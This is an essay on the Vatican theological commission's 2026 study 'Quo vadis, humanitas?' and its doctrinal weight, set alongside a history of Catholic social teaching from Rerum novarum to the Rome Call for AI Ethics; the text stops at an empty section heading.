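# "Quo vadis, humanitas?" and Pope Leo XIV's comparison of AI to a new industrial revolution

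## What the document is and what authority it has

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Latin for "Where are you going, humanity?") is a Catholic study of what it means to be human amid artificial intelligence, biotechnology and plans to redesign the human being. The International Theological Commission, a group of up to thirty theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, wrote the study, and Pope Leo XIV approved it before the Vatican published it on 4 March 2026. Ten months earlier, Leo had explained his papal name by comparing AI to the industrial revolution, which Leo XIII had addressed in 1891 with *Rerum novarum*, the first of the modern papal letters on work and the economy. The study quotes that explanation in its fourth paragraph, but its history and rank are evidence against reading the whole study as the pope's own development of his comparison.

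*Quo vadis, humanitas?*, by the International Theological Commission, starts from the view that human beings are capable of great things but also fragile, and that an honest account must include both. The commission welcomes what technology has done for health, knowledge and communication. It objects to transhumanism, which hopes to overcome ageing and even death by technical means, and to posthumanism, which sees no fixed human form worth preserving. The commission judges that both begin from a dislike of the human condition as it is. It instead sees life as a vocation, both a gift from God and a call that each person answers freely. On this view, the wish to go beyond oneself is good, but it is fulfilled by grace and cannot be fulfilled by any device. The closing pages discuss the poor, and Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, highlights the commission's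 fear that technical progress will serve the powerful and sweep the weakest away as "collateral damage".

### How the commission wrote it

Work on "Quo vadis, humanitas?" began under Pope Francis. The commission sits in five-year terms, and its tenth opened with a plenary session on 22 November 2022, according to the International Theological Commission's *Documentation* page, about two and a half years before Leo's election in May 2025. A sub-commission of nine, led by the Spanish priest Javier Prades López, prepared the text. Its members discussed the subject among themselves and with the full commission from 2022 to 2025, and the commission unanimously approved the text at its 2025 plenary session.

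The text then went to Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who presides over the commission as head of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith (the doctrinal office). After obtaining Leo's approval, Fernández authorised publication on 9 February 2026. Piro, in *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology*, gives 9 February as the date of the pope's approval. The document's preliminary note, which is the safer source, gives it as the date of Fernández's authorisation.

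Leo can have had only a limited influence on the study, because the theologians had been working on their theme for more than two years when he made his comparison in May 2025. They quote it once in the introduction, to show that the question of the human being has become urgent. The first chapter reviews Catholic teaching on technology since the 1960s, with a paragraph each on Paul VI, John Paul II, Benedict XVI, Francis and Leo.

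The commission wanted to mark sixty years since *Gaudium et spes*, the constitution on the Church in the modern world issued in 1965 by the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops. The document takes its central term, vocation, from the council, along with the method of sorting what is good in a culture from what is harmful, which Catholic writers call discernment. SIR's *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, a report by the Italian bishops' news agency, accordingly presents the text as an exercise in discernment and not a condemnation of technology.

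### The four chapters

The document has 164 numbered paragraphs, in an introduction, four chapters and a conclusion. Each chapter has a main category, and the order of these categories forms an argument.

In the first chapter, the International Theological Commission observes that any idea of development presupposes an ideal by which to tell progress from decline, so nobody can judge a technology without some view of what human beings are for. The second chapter bases that view on vocation, describing people as creatures who live in time, in places and among others, and who become themselves by responding to a call. This leads to the third chapter's subject, identity, which the commission says its earlier documents had not explicitly explored. It treats identity as both a gift and a task, since a person receives a body, a family and a history, and still has to make something of them.

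The fourth category is the "dramatic condition" of human life. "Dramatic" here has its theatrical sense, in which the outcome depends on what free characters do. The commission holds that no one can deduce a human identity in advance from a definition of human nature. Each person works it out in particular circumstances, with real risk of failure and suffering, in an exchange between God's freedom and their own. The exchange is unequal, since God acts first and the person responds. The last chapter follows this drama through sin and salvation, and the conclusion presents divinisation, in which grace lets human beings share in God's life, as the true way of becoming human.

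The main discussion of AI takes up six paragraphs of the first chapter (36 to 41). Much of the text around them is theology.

### The International Theological Commission

Paul VI founded the commission in 1969, after the first Synod of Bishops proposed it. In 1982, John Paul II gave it permanent statutes in the letter *Tredecim Anni*, which defined its duty as studying important doctrinal problems, especially new ones, to help the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. The pope appoints members for five years from names that the head of the doctrinal office proposes after consulting the bishops' conferences. Either the pope or the head of the doctrinal office sets the questions the commission studies.

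The International Theological Commission had written about human nature before, and lists earlier documents on human development and salvation (1976), the dignity and rights of the person (1983) and the human being as the image of God (2004). Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV increases lay appointments to International Theology Commission* (2026) reports that Leo named new members on 19 October 2026 for the term that runs to 2031, with only six members returning. In *Membri della Commissione Teologica Internazionale* (2026), his address to their first session on 25 November, Leo XIV set out their two subjects, which do not include AI: the Church's Tradition and the cultural forms in which it hands on the faith.

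### What Vatican texts ask of Catholics

The Vatican issues many kinds of text, and newspapers tend to report all of them as what "the Vatican says". The standard guide to their differing weight is the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians that Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Benedict XVI, signed. (The Congregation is the older name of the doctrinal office.) It distinguishes the responses that Catholics owe to different exercises of teaching authority:

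- When the Magisterium infallibly declares that God has revealed something, Catholics owe it the assent of faith.
- When it teaches definitively a truth closely bound up with revelation, they must firmly accept and hold it.
- When it teaches without meaning to settle the matter for good, it asks for "religious submission of will and intellect". This means a sincere effort to accept the teaching inwardly, and outward compliance alone does not satisfy it.
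- When it intervenes in a question that mixes principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", loyal acceptance remains the rule, but a theologian may question the timing, the form or even the content. The instruction concedes that some such interventions have had deficiencies.

Nearly everything the popes have taught about economics and technology falls under the last two headings. The table below roughly ranks the texts that matter most for AI. It includes *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican's doctrinal and education offices issued in January 2025 with Francis's approval, and *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on the human person in the time of AI.

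| Kind of text | Whose teaching it is | Example | What it asks of Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council constitution | The bishops together with the pope | *Gaudium et spes* | Religious submission at least; more where it restates settled doctrine |
| Encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church | The pope | *Rerum novarum*, *Magnifica humanitas* | Religious submission to its doctrine; more room for questions about its practical judgements |
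| Doctrinal note that the pope has expressly approved | The doctrinal office, sharing in the pope's ordinary teaching authority | *Antiqua et nova* | The same kind of response, usually with less weight |
| Papal address or message | The pope, often to one audience | Leo's May 2025 speech on his name | Varies with the content and with how often he repeats it |
| Commission study | A group of theologians | *Quo vadis, humanitas?* | A serious hearing, but no assent |

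The order is a rule of thumb. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith tells theologians to weigh the nature of a document, how insistently the Church repeats a teaching, and how the teaching is worded. A pope who mentions the resurrection in a short speech is repeating something Catholics must believe, while a paragraph on wages in an encyclical may rest on economic facts that have since changed.

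The comparison of AI with the industrial revolution is partly a judgement of this second sort, because it rests on history and a forecast about work. A Catholic can doubt that the two upheavals are much alike and still accept everything Leo teaches about the dignity of workers.

### What Leo's approval means

According to the preliminary note, the commission's members approved the text *in forma specifica* ("in specific form"), which means the theologians answer for it together. Under the statutes in John Paul II's letter, a text that the members approve only in general terms may appear as the personal work of its writers and does not commit the commission. In Church law, a pope who approves another body's act in specific form makes it his own, but here the phrase describes the commission's vote.

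The statutes allow publication of a text that a majority has approved, provided the Holy See raises no difficulty. A pope who allows a study to be published on those terms has found no reason to stop it and probably thinks it useful, but his permission does not make it papal teaching.

*Donum Veritatis* gives a share in the pope's own teaching authority to documents of the doctrinal office that he expressly approves. This rule does not cover documents of the International Theological Commission, which is a separate body with an advisory task. The commission's 1975 theses, *The Ecclesiastical Magisterium and Theology*, reserve the Magisterium to the bishops in communion with the pope and treat theologians separately.

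The commission's 2007 study of limbo, the state that medieval theologians proposed for infants who die without baptism, is a well-documented precedent. The commission found grounds for hoping that such infants are saved. Its members approved the text in specific form, and their presiding cardinal authorised publication after Benedict XVI gave his approval, almost exactly the sequence followed in 2026. In the text, published by the Holy See (2007), the theologians still called limbo "a possible theological hypothesis", although many people thought they had abolished it. Luis Ladaria, then the commission's secretary and later head of the doctrinal office, said in ZENIT's *Limbo Document About Hope, Says Official* (2007) that the study was not a teaching of the Magisterium but had "a certain theological authority".

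Ladaria's phrase also fits the 2026 text. About thirty scholars from many countries agreed on the text after arguing for three years under the doctrinal office's supervision, and their agreement carries some weight in Catholic debate. The passages it quotes from councils and popes keep whatever authority they already had. The authority of the commission's own contributions, including its account of transhumanism, depends on the strength of their arguments.

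Headlines rarely reflect the commission's advisory status. In September 2026 the commission published a companion study on ecology, also the work of a sub-commission that met from 2022 to 2025. The Catholic news agency ZENIT titled its report on the study *A New Sin* (2026), although an advisory body has no power to add to the list of sins.

### The principles of Social Doctrine

Social Doctrine is the Church's teaching on the economy, work, politics and society, developed since *Rerum novarum*. Its principles have more authority than any single application, because popes and councils have repeated them for decades while the applications changed. Six of these principles recur in the Vatican's texts on AI.

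Human dignity is the foundation of the others. The International Theological Commission calls it infinite and traces it to "a free gift that precedes us". If nobody earns dignity, illness, poverty or a lack of useful skills cannot reduce it, and neither can a machine that does a person's work better.

The council defines the common good as the set of social conditions that allow people, as groups and as individuals, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. This differs from total welfare, because a policy that makes a country richer on average by shutting one group out of its schools or courts damages the common good, however large the gain.

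Solidarity is the commitment to the common good among people who depend on one another. John Paul II described it as a firm and lasting resolve, not vague compassion, since all are responsible for all. Subsidiarity, which Pius XI formulated in 1931, is the principle that higher authorities should not take over what people, families and local bodies can do themselves, but should help where they cannot cope. The two principles correct each other, because solidarity alone could justify a state that runs everything, while subsidiarity alone could excuse one that does nothing for a poor town.

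The universal destination of goods is the belief that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone. The Church defends private property, but as a means to this end, so an owner's claim is never absolute. Much of the Catholic argument about who should profit from a new technology starts from this belief.

Integral human development is the principle closest to the subject of the 2026 study. The phrase goes back to Paul VI, who in 1967 asked for the development "of each human being and of the whole human being", in the translation the commission uses. Progress that reaches only some people fails the requirement to develop "each" human being. The requirement to develop the "whole" human being is harder for human enhancement to meet, because a technology could improve everyone's memory or lengthen everyone's life and still fail if people lost their ties to one another or to God in the process.

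## Rerum novarum and the industrial revolution, 1891 to 1991

Social Doctrine began with an argument about factory workers. By the 1880s, industry in western Europe and the United States had drawn millions of people into crowded cities, where most owned nothing but their capacity to work. Writers called the resulting troubles "the social question". Crisis Magazine's *Von Ketteler, Leo XIII and John Paul II on the “Social Question”* traces them to a surplus of labour, which grew as farmers left poor land for the towns and craftsmen lost their trades to more efficient factories. Several people competed for each job, so employers could cut pay and lengthen hours. In most countries, a worker who fell ill or grew old had no income.

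Economic liberals held that the state should enforce contracts between adults and otherwise leave the market alone. Socialists blamed private ownership of land and factories and wanted common ownership instead. Their support was growing, and in 1890 the German Social Democrats won more votes than any other party. Leo XIII rejected both positions in *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical dated 15 May 1891.

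The title comes from the Latin *res novae*, "new things", which Roman writers often used to mean political upheaval. The Vatican's English version accordingly opens with "the spirit of revolutionary change". Later popes have used the phrase more broadly, for the social changes of an age that the Church must address in its teaching. Historians usually place 1891 in the second industrial revolution, the period of steel, electricity and chemicals that began around 1870. The first, based on steam and cotton, had started in Britain about a century earlier.

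### Property, duties and the state

Leo XIII argues first that workers had lost the protection of the old craft guilds, which governments abolished in the eighteenth century without putting anything in their place. This left workers "isolated and helpless" before their employers. He adds that public law had set religion aside, that lenders practised usury in new forms, and that a few very rich men had gained control of hiring and trade and laid on the poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself". He says little about machines. He mentions industrial growth and scientific discoveries in his opening lines, then writes about ownership, bargaining power and law.

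Leo XIII addresses the socialist remedy first because he thinks it would hurt the workers it is meant to help. A labourer who saves part of his pay and buys a plot of land holds his wages "under another form", so a state that takes the plot takes the wages. He then argues from human nature that people must have things they can keep, because they can foresee tomorrow's needs, whereas animals need only what lies within reach. Someone who clears and tills a field leaves "the impress of his personality" on it and has a claim to the result. He adds that parents need productive property to hand on because they must provide for their children, and that the family is older than the state. He answers the objection that God gave the earth to everyone by saying that God assigned no part of it to anyone in particular and left human industry and law to settle the boundaries.

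The argument from tilling suits a peasant better than a mill owner, whose employees do the work. John Paul II (1991), in *Centesimus Annus*, acknowledged that Leo XIII was thinking mainly of land. Pius XI (1931), in *Quadragesimo Anno*, had already narrowed the claim. He held that labour gives a title to its product only when people work in their own name, and that when one person works on another's property, neither may claim the whole product. Many defenders of property overlook Leo XIII's conclusion that, since ownership is so valuable, the law should help as many people as possible to become owners. He also held that the rich must give to the poor from what they have left over, but as a duty of charity that the law cannot enforce except in extreme need.

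Leo XIII denies that the classes are natural enemies, since "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". Workers must do the work they have fairly agreed to do, leave their employer's person and property unharmed, and avoid violence. Employers must respect workers as persons, give them time for religion and family, never impose work beyond their strength or unsuited to their age and sex, and, above all, pay them justly. He also tells the poor that inequality is natural and that hardship will always be part of human life, which gave socialists some reason to accuse the Church of preaching resignation.

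Leo XIII gives the state a larger role than liberals allowed. He argues that wage-earners have a special claim on public protection because the rich can shield themselves. When a class suffers harm that nothing else can prevent, the authorities must step in, and he gives degrading conditions and excessive hours as examples. He wants shorter days for miners and no factory work for children until their bodies and minds are ready. He also considers women suited by nature to work at home. But the law must go no further than the remedy requires, and a government may not absorb the family or drain private property through taxation.

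Leo XIII also held that the state may not ban workers' associations as such, because people have a natural right to form them. He placed much of his practical hope in these associations, whether they consisted of workers alone or included employers. He wanted them to try to secure steady work for their members, settle disputes by committee, and keep a fund for accidents, sickness and old age. He urged Catholics to found their own because he believed that secret leaders ran many of the existing unions on principles hostile to Christianity.

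### Why agreeing to a wage does not make it just

The most closely reasoned passage concerns pay. Liberals argued that free consent settles wages, so that an employer who pays the agreed sum owes nothing more. Leo XIII thinks this leaves something out, and his reply runs in five steps:

1. Work is personal. A man's strength belongs to him, and if nothing else mattered he could sell it for any wage or give it away.
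2. Work is also necessary, because he cannot live without what it brings in.
3. Preserving one's life is a duty, and nobody may bargain a duty away.
4. Everyone therefore has a right to obtain what life requires, and the poor can obtain it only by working.
5. So there is a minimum that no contract can override: wages must be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner".

Suppose a weaver needs 12 shillings a week for food, rent and fuel, and the only mill within reach offers 9. If he accepts, Leo XIII would call the bargain unjust because the weaver had no acceptable way to refuse. This holds even if, as a liberal would say, he consented and prefers 9 shillings to nothing. Leo describes a worker who accepts such terms out of necessity as "the victim of force and injustice". The argument sets a minimum and does not entitle workers to everything they produce, so if the mill offers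 13 shillings and the weaver hopes for 15, the two may settle the figure between them.

The third step is the most open to dispute. A liberal could answer that people may risk their own lives, and that a mill offering 9 shillings leaves the weaver better off than if it had never opened. Leo XIII's reply depends on his belief that human life belongs to God. He uses the same reasoning to deny that workers can sign away their day of rest, since God's right is at stake as well as theirs. A reader who does not share this belief can still defend a minimum wage by arguing that hungry people bargain badly, but that argument would allow exceptions that Leo's does not.

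Leo XIII defined the minimum wage as enough to support the wage-earner alone, although in his next paragraph he imagines a wage that also supports a wife and children. He did not say what a failing business owes its workers. In 1931 Pius XI wrote that the wage must support a family, but that workers may not demand so much that they ruin the firm. If a firm earns too little because its owner is idle or has ignored technical progress, he may not use this as an excuse to cut pay. If others force him to sell below a just price, they share the guilt for the low wages he pays. Pius XI also required that wages be set with employment in mind, since he thought that wages that are too high or too low both put people out of work.

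A larger gap was that the just wage governs the terms of a job, so it does not help a person whom nobody wants to hire. Leo XIII's argument is well suited to a technology that makes workers cheaper to exploit, but Catholics would need to start from other principles to address one that makes workers unnecessary. John Paul II did so in 1981, when he argued that the universal destination of goods creates a duty to pay unemployment benefits.

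### Influence and criticism

Later popes claimed that *Rerum novarum* had great influence. Pius XI called it the Magna Charta of Christian social action. He credited it with the growth of Catholic unions and much of the new labour law, and thought the labour standards agreed after the First World War matched it so closely "as to seem consciously taken therefrom". John Paul II thought that it and related Church teaching had influenced reforms of pensions, health insurance and accident compensation.

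Popes writing for an encyclical's anniversary are not neutral about its influence, and a law can resemble an encyclical without having been caused by it. Germany introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance between 1883 and 1889, before Leo XIII issued Rerum novarum. Pius XI admitted that some governments had acted earlier, and that socialist and communist unions still had more members than Catholic ones. John Paul II credited the workers' movement with an important part in the reforms.

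There is better evidence that the encyclical affected Catholics themselves. Some had regarded any workers' union as revolutionary, and those who organised unions could now cite the pope. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Rerum Novarum* (1911) says the wage doctrine was centuries old but that nobody had stated it before "with such precision and authority". The priest and reformer John A. Ryan was a notable advocate of the doctrine in the United States. *Quadragesimo Anno*, an account of the 1931 encyclical, cites David O'Brien's argument that Pius XI vindicated Ryan's work and the American bishops' social programme of 1919.

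Historians often object that *Rerum novarum* came late. Britain had restricted children's hours in textile mills in 1833, and Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848. By 1891 many workers had left the Church, and Leo XIII hoped that Catholic associations would bring some of them back. Defenders reply that Catholics were already addressing the social question before the encyclical. Wilhelm von Ketteler, the bishop of Mainz, was among the first churchmen to do so, and Crisis Magazine reports that Leo XIII acknowledged a debt to him. This defends Ketteler better than it defends the papacy, which did not devote an encyclical to the subject until more than forty years after his first sermons on it. Still, Leo XIII was ahead of many in his own Church. According to Pius XI, some Catholics found the letter suspect and even offensive because it was so new.

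Critics also say that Leo XIII looked back to the guilds. He blamed the workers' misery partly on the guilds' disappearance, praised what they had achieved, and hoped for associations of employers and workers together, although a steelworks had little in common with a workshop where an apprentice might become a master. Parts of the text count against this criticism. Leo XIII wrote that unions should suit "the requirements of this our age", accepted unions of workers alone, and declined to prescribe how they should organise. He took from the guilds the idea that workers need a body of their own, but did not call for the guilds to be restored.

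### Quadragesimo anno, 1931

Pius XI's proposals were closer to the guilds than Leo XIII's had been. Writing forty years later, during the Great Depression, he thought the labour market divided employers and workers "as into battle lines". He wanted everyone in an industry, from owners to labourers, to belong to a self-governing body that would look after their common interests. He then described a system "recently" introduced, plainly that of Fascist Italy although he did not name it, in which the state recognised a single syndicate for each side of a trade and forbade strikes. He listed its advantages, including the repression of socialist organisations, before reporting the fear that the state was replacing free activity and serving political ends. This was very mild criticism of a dictatorship, and it shows the risk of a plan for class harmony that does not protect the weaker side's power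 to refuse.

Pius XI's formulation of subsidiarity, which limits what higher authorities may take over, has lasted longer, as has his revised account of economic power. Leo XIII had described rich employers facing poor workers. By 1931, Pius XI saw a "despotic economic dictatorship" held by a few people who often managed other people's money and decided who could borrow. He expected them to fight for supremacy in the economy and then for control of the state, after which states would use their economic strength against one another. He therefore thought the state could properly reserve to itself certain kinds of property that carry too much power to leave in private hands.

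Pius XI did not see this as a concession to socialism. He wrote that moderate socialists had come close to Christian reformers on class struggle and private ownership but still treated society as an arrangement for material advantage, so no one could be both "a good Catholic and a true socialist".

### Laborem exercens, 1981

Popes after Pius XI turned from conflict within industrial nations to inequality between rich and poor countries. John Paul II (1981) returned to the subject of work in *Laborem Exercens*, written for the ninetieth anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. In its first numbered section, he writes that the world is on the eve of developments that, "according to many experts", will affect work and production "no less than the industrial revolution of the last century".

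The comparison was 44 years old in papal teaching when Leo XIV applied it to AI. John Paul II had made it more cautiously, attributing it to experts and listing automation as only the first of four causes, alongside more expensive energy and raw materials, the limits and pollution of nature, and the demands of formerly subject peoples. He thought the changes might leave millions of skilled workers unemployed "at least for a time" or in need of retraining, and might slow the growth of prosperity in rich countries while bringing relief to poor ones. He added that it was not the Church's task to analyze these consequences scientifically.

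To judge such changes, John Paul II distinguished two senses of work. In the objective sense, work is the activity and its results, including the technology people use. In the subjective sense, it is the act of a person who plans, decides and develops by working. The dignity of work comes from the person who does it, so a cleaner's job has the same basic dignity as a surgeon's. Work, he wrote, is "for man" and not man "for work". Technology is normally man's ally, because it makes work easier and increases what people can produce. It becomes "almost his enemy" when it takes away a worker's job or removes the satisfaction, creativity and responsibility from it.

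#### The priority of labour over capital

John Paul II's central principle is that labour has priority over capital. He uses "capital" to mean natural resources and the tools, machines and knowledge that people use to transform them. He calls labour the "primary efficient cause" of production and capital an "instrumental cause", terms that come from scholastic philosophy. A carpenter needs a saw to cut a plank, but only the carpenter has a purpose in making the cut. The carpenter is the efficient cause, the one who brings the result about, and the saw is the instrument.

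The pope's argument starts from where capital comes from. Every worker inherits natural resources, which John Paul II regards as a gift from the Creator, and the tools, factories and computers that earlier workers made. Capital is thus largely stored human work, and anyone who sets it against labour sets the work of past generations against that of the living. He calls the underlying mistake economism, which means considering human work only for its economic purpose. A firm or government makes this mistake when it treats people themselves as one more input, not when its accountant enters wages and machine costs as comparable inputs.

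The principle also rests on a moral argument. Capital is a collection of things, and only a human being is a person, so the person comes first. This argument is stronger than the one about causes because it does not depend on how much of the product each contributes. The argument about causes has limits even in Catholic teaching. Pius XI had rejected the idea that either labour or property alone could claim what both had produced. Labour would also be harder to call the primary cause if machines came to do most of the work with little human direction. John Paul II insisted that instruments remain subordinate to human labour "no matter how perfect they may be", but he was thinking of machines that people operate.

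John Paul II concludes from this priority that ownership of the means of production, whether private or public, is legitimate only if they serve labour. He rejects "rigid" capitalism, which treats private ownership as an untouchable dogma, and he allows society to take over some means of production in suitable conditions. But a state that nationalises a factory may only replace one group of controllers with another. If ownership were truly shared, each worker could regard himself as part-owner of "the great workbench" at which everyone works. John Paul II suggests joint ownership, profit-sharing and a voice in management as possible ways to achieve this, but does not claim that all of them will work.

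For most people, however, access to the world's goods still comes through pay, so he calls the just wage the key test of a whole economic system. He extends responsibility for it beyond the direct employer to "indirect employers", including states, trade agreements and multinational companies, because they shape what the direct employer can pay. He also departs from the old hope of guild-like harmony, writing that modern unions grew out of workers' struggle to protect their rights against owners and that industrial societies cannot do without them.

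### Centesimus annus, 1991

Ten years later, after communism had collapsed in eastern Europe, John Paul II marked the centenary of *Rerum novarum* by rereading it. He credited Leo XIII with foreseeing that socialism would harm the workers it promised to help. He thought socialism's basic error was to reduce the human being to a part of the social mechanism, with no real room for free choice. He wrote that Leo XIII's principles belonged to Catholic doctrine, but that his own comments on recent events were not meant as definitive judgements.

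Many readers wanted to know whether John Paul II now endorsed capitalism. Crisis Magazine's *Capitalism with a Heart* says he approved the market economy "beyond a shadow of a doubt", within limits. If capitalism means an economy that gives a positive role to business, markets, private property and human creativity, he approves of it, though he would prefer to call it a "business economy" or a "free economy". If it means economic freedom without a strong legal framework to make it serve human freedom as a whole, he rejects it. The article is right that he approves of the market economy, but his insistence on a legal framework allows a good deal of regulation, and elsewhere in the text he asks society and the state to control the market so that everyone's basic needs are met.

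John Paul II also revised Leo XIII's account of property. The decisive factor of production had once been land, and later capital such as machines and equipment. Now it was increasingly knowledge, and owning "know-how, technology and skill" had become no less important than owning land. John Paul II welcomed this change because it showed that people themselves are the main resource, but he also saw that it created a new kind of poverty. Employers in 1891 exploited workers because they needed cheap labour, whereas many people in 1991, perhaps the majority, lacked the knowledge to enter the modern economy at all. Development took place "over their heads". This exclusion also happened in rich countries, where constant changes in production made old skills worthless and people who could not keep up were easily pushed aside.

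## The Vatican on computers, the internet and AI before Leo XIV, 1965 to April 2025

The encyclicals on labour dealt mainly with wages, property and unions. In other texts from the 1960s onwards, the Vatican asked what technical progress is for and who should direct it. It welcomed nearly every invention it discussed, but grew more doubtful that people would stay in control of what they had made.

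The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) says that human inventions do not compete with God, and calls the triumphs of the human race "a sign of God's grace". It accepts that the sciences have their own laws and methods, which believers must respect. But it values greater justice and wider brotherhood above technical advances, because these supply the material for human progress but cannot bring it about by themselves. For example, a new fertiliser may double a harvest, but whether hungry people eat the grain depends on prices, land and politics.

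The bishops add that responsibility grows with power, and that humanity had become powerful enough to destroy itself. They judge any human activity by whether it serves the genuine good of humanity and lets people pursue their whole vocation. Two Catholics could apply this test to the same machine and disagree, and the bishops acknowledge that the Church does not always have the solution to a particular problem.

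In *Populorum Progressio* (1967), Paul VI discussed poor countries that were building up their industries. He called industrialisation necessary for economic growth and said it was not to blame for the hardship and conflict that had come with it. He blamed three economic ideas that had developed alongside it: that profit is the main spur to progress, that free competition is the supreme rule, and that owners of the means of production have absolute rights. If he was right, a country could industrialise without that hardship and conflict by rejecting these ideas. He also extended Leo XIII's argument about wages to trade, writing that consent alone does not make a contract fair when one nation is far stronger than the other.

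Paul VI was less confident about what would follow industrialisation. He warned that technocracy, "the reign of technology", could do as much harm to the world of tomorrow as liberalism had done to the world of yesterday. He called every kind of progress a two-edged sword, since people need it to grow but become its slaves if they treat it as the highest good.

### The technocratic paradigm

Paul VI had blamed economic ideas rather than machines, but later popes came to think that technology itself embodies ideas. In 1981 John Paul II still judged automation mostly by its effects on workers. Benedict XVI wrote in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) that technology is "never merely technology", because it expresses what people hope for. He valued it for reducing risks and saving labour, and saw it as a response to God's command to till and keep the earth. He thought the danger began when people asked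 only how to do something, not why, so that efficiency became their only standard.

Benedict also warned that the development of peoples goes wrong if humanity expects to re-create itself through the "wonders" of technology. Writing during a financial crisis, he compared this to an economy that relies on the "wonders" of finance. He reasoned by analogy with individuals, who shape who they become through free choices but build on a self they did not make. This is a good reason to doubt that self-creation could ever be complete, but it does not establish how much change is too much. A vaccine also alters the body a person received, and Benedict did not object to medicine, so he would need a further argument to separate improving human nature from replacing it.

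In *Laudato si*, an encyclical on the environment, Francis (2015) called the wider problem the "technocratic paradigm". He began with gratitude for two centuries of inventions, from steam engines to robotics, and praised the beauty of aircraft and skyscrapers. He objected to a way of thinking that had spread beyond its proper place. In the laboratory, a person uses a rational method to gain control over an object. When people approach everything this way, they treat nature as formless material from which to extract all they can. The same attitude then comes to dominate the economy, where people accept every technical advance for the sake of profit, and finally politics.

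Francis concluded that technological products are not neutral, because they shape how people live, usually in the interests of powerful groups. In a city laid out for cars, for example, nobody forces residents to drive, but life is harder for a family without a car once the shops have moved to the ring road. A decision that seemed to be about engineering has determined what kind of society people will live in. Francis also asked who holds the power that new technologies give, and thought it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to have it.

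Francis wrote that it is now inconceivable to use technology as a mere instrument, but soon afterwards he wrote that people are free to limit and direct it. These claims are compatible only if escaping the technocratic paradigm is possible but difficult. His example of cooperatives of small producers who choose less polluting methods suggests he thought people would escape it more easily together than alone. A weakness of the idea is that a critic can trace nearly any modern fault to the paradigm. Francis also offers no way to measure how far a particular society has succumbed to it.

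### Computers and the internet

The Vatican was much more optimistic about communications technology. Pius XII had called the media "gifts of God" in 1957, and John Paul II (1990), in *The Christian Message in a Computer Culture*, was nearly as enthusiastic about computers. He was grateful for "vast man-made artificial memories" that would give people instant access to human knowledge and Church teaching. He hoped that computer networks would help the Church hear public opinion more clearly, and he trusted young people to use them for dialogue between peoples. He asked users to bring a moral vision to computers but named almost no specific dangers.

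Twelve years later, the Vatican's media office published two texts on the internet, both dated 22 February 2002. At their presentation, reported by the Vatican (2002), a speaker called the internet an opportunity and a challenge, "not a threat". The Pontifical Council for Social Communications' *Ethics in Internet* (2002) praises it as a tool for education, trade, political participation and contact between cultures. The council nevertheless had several fears:

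- The "digital divide" would leave people and countries without access even further behind. The council wanted public institutions to provide free information online in many languages.
- Western secular culture would overwhelm traditional societies, especially their ideas about marriage and family.
- Authoritarian governments would block information that embarrassed them, while in democracies access to the media would depend on wealth.
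- Constant competition would push online journalism towards rumour and sensation, and blur news with advertising.
- People would use customised news to shut out unfamiliar ideas, until the public became "a multitude of audiences of one".

The last fear now looks justified, although the council expected users to put up the barriers themselves and did not describe companies that choose what each person sees to hold their attention. It did observe that power was moving from states to multinational corporations, and that radical libertarians and entrepreneurs shared an interest in an internet without rules.

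The council opposed prior censorship by governments, wanted existing laws against fraud, libel and child pornography to apply online, and preferred that industry regulate itself. But it said that companies had to be serious about industry codes of ethics, that representatives of the public had to help write and enforce them, and that violations had to carry penalties, including public censure.

The Pontifical Council for Social Communications' companion text, *The Church and Internet* (2002), told Church leaders that "hanging back timidly from fear of technology" was unacceptable. The council suggested a voluntary system for certifying Catholic websites, since readers could not easily distinguish official teaching from eccentric opinion. It also said that "there are no sacraments on the Internet." A website could lead people towards a parish, but could not replace worship among people who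 are physically together. The Vatican later used similar reasoning about AI in schools and hospitals.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Vatican's first prominent initiative on AI was a voluntary agreement, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). The academy is a Vatican institute that relates Catholic teaching on the sanctity of life to new questions in science and law (Fortune, 2020). Five people signed the agreement on 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister.

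The signatories promised to seek AI that serves every person and does not aim only at greater profit or "the gradual replacement of people in the workplace". They used the word "algorethics" for the practice of building ethical principles into a system from the start of its design, and adopted six of them:

- **Transparency:** people must be able to understand AI systems.
- **Inclusion:** the systems must take everyone's needs into account and discriminate against nobody.
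- **Responsibility:** someone must always answer for what a machine does.
- **Impartiality:** the systems must neither follow biases nor create them.
- **Reliability:** the systems must work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** the systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

These principles are hard to oppose, partly because they leave the difficult choices open. They give a bank no guidance on how much accuracy to give up for a credit model its customers can understand, or on which of several conflicting measures of fairness to use. The most specific proposals are elsewhere in the text, where the signatories say they will consider a "duty of explanation" for automated decisions and call for new regulation of high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

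According to *The call*, a page on the Rome Call's website, signatories "commit to follow and comply" with the principles. The text provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties, so a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment at most. The agreement therefore fails the test that the Vatican's media office set for industry codes in 2002.

Its defenders can reply that the signatories never meant it to replace law, since they called legal regulation indispensable in some cases. It also gave companies, governments and churches a common vocabulary. Francis endorsed it, according to the FAO (2021), and the Pontifical Academy for Life later listed Cisco, Qualcomm, Salesforce, many universities and representatives of the major religions as supporters. The long list of signatories is evidence that the Vatican can bring people together, but not that any company built its products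 differently.

### Francis's two appeals of 2024 and Vatican City's rules

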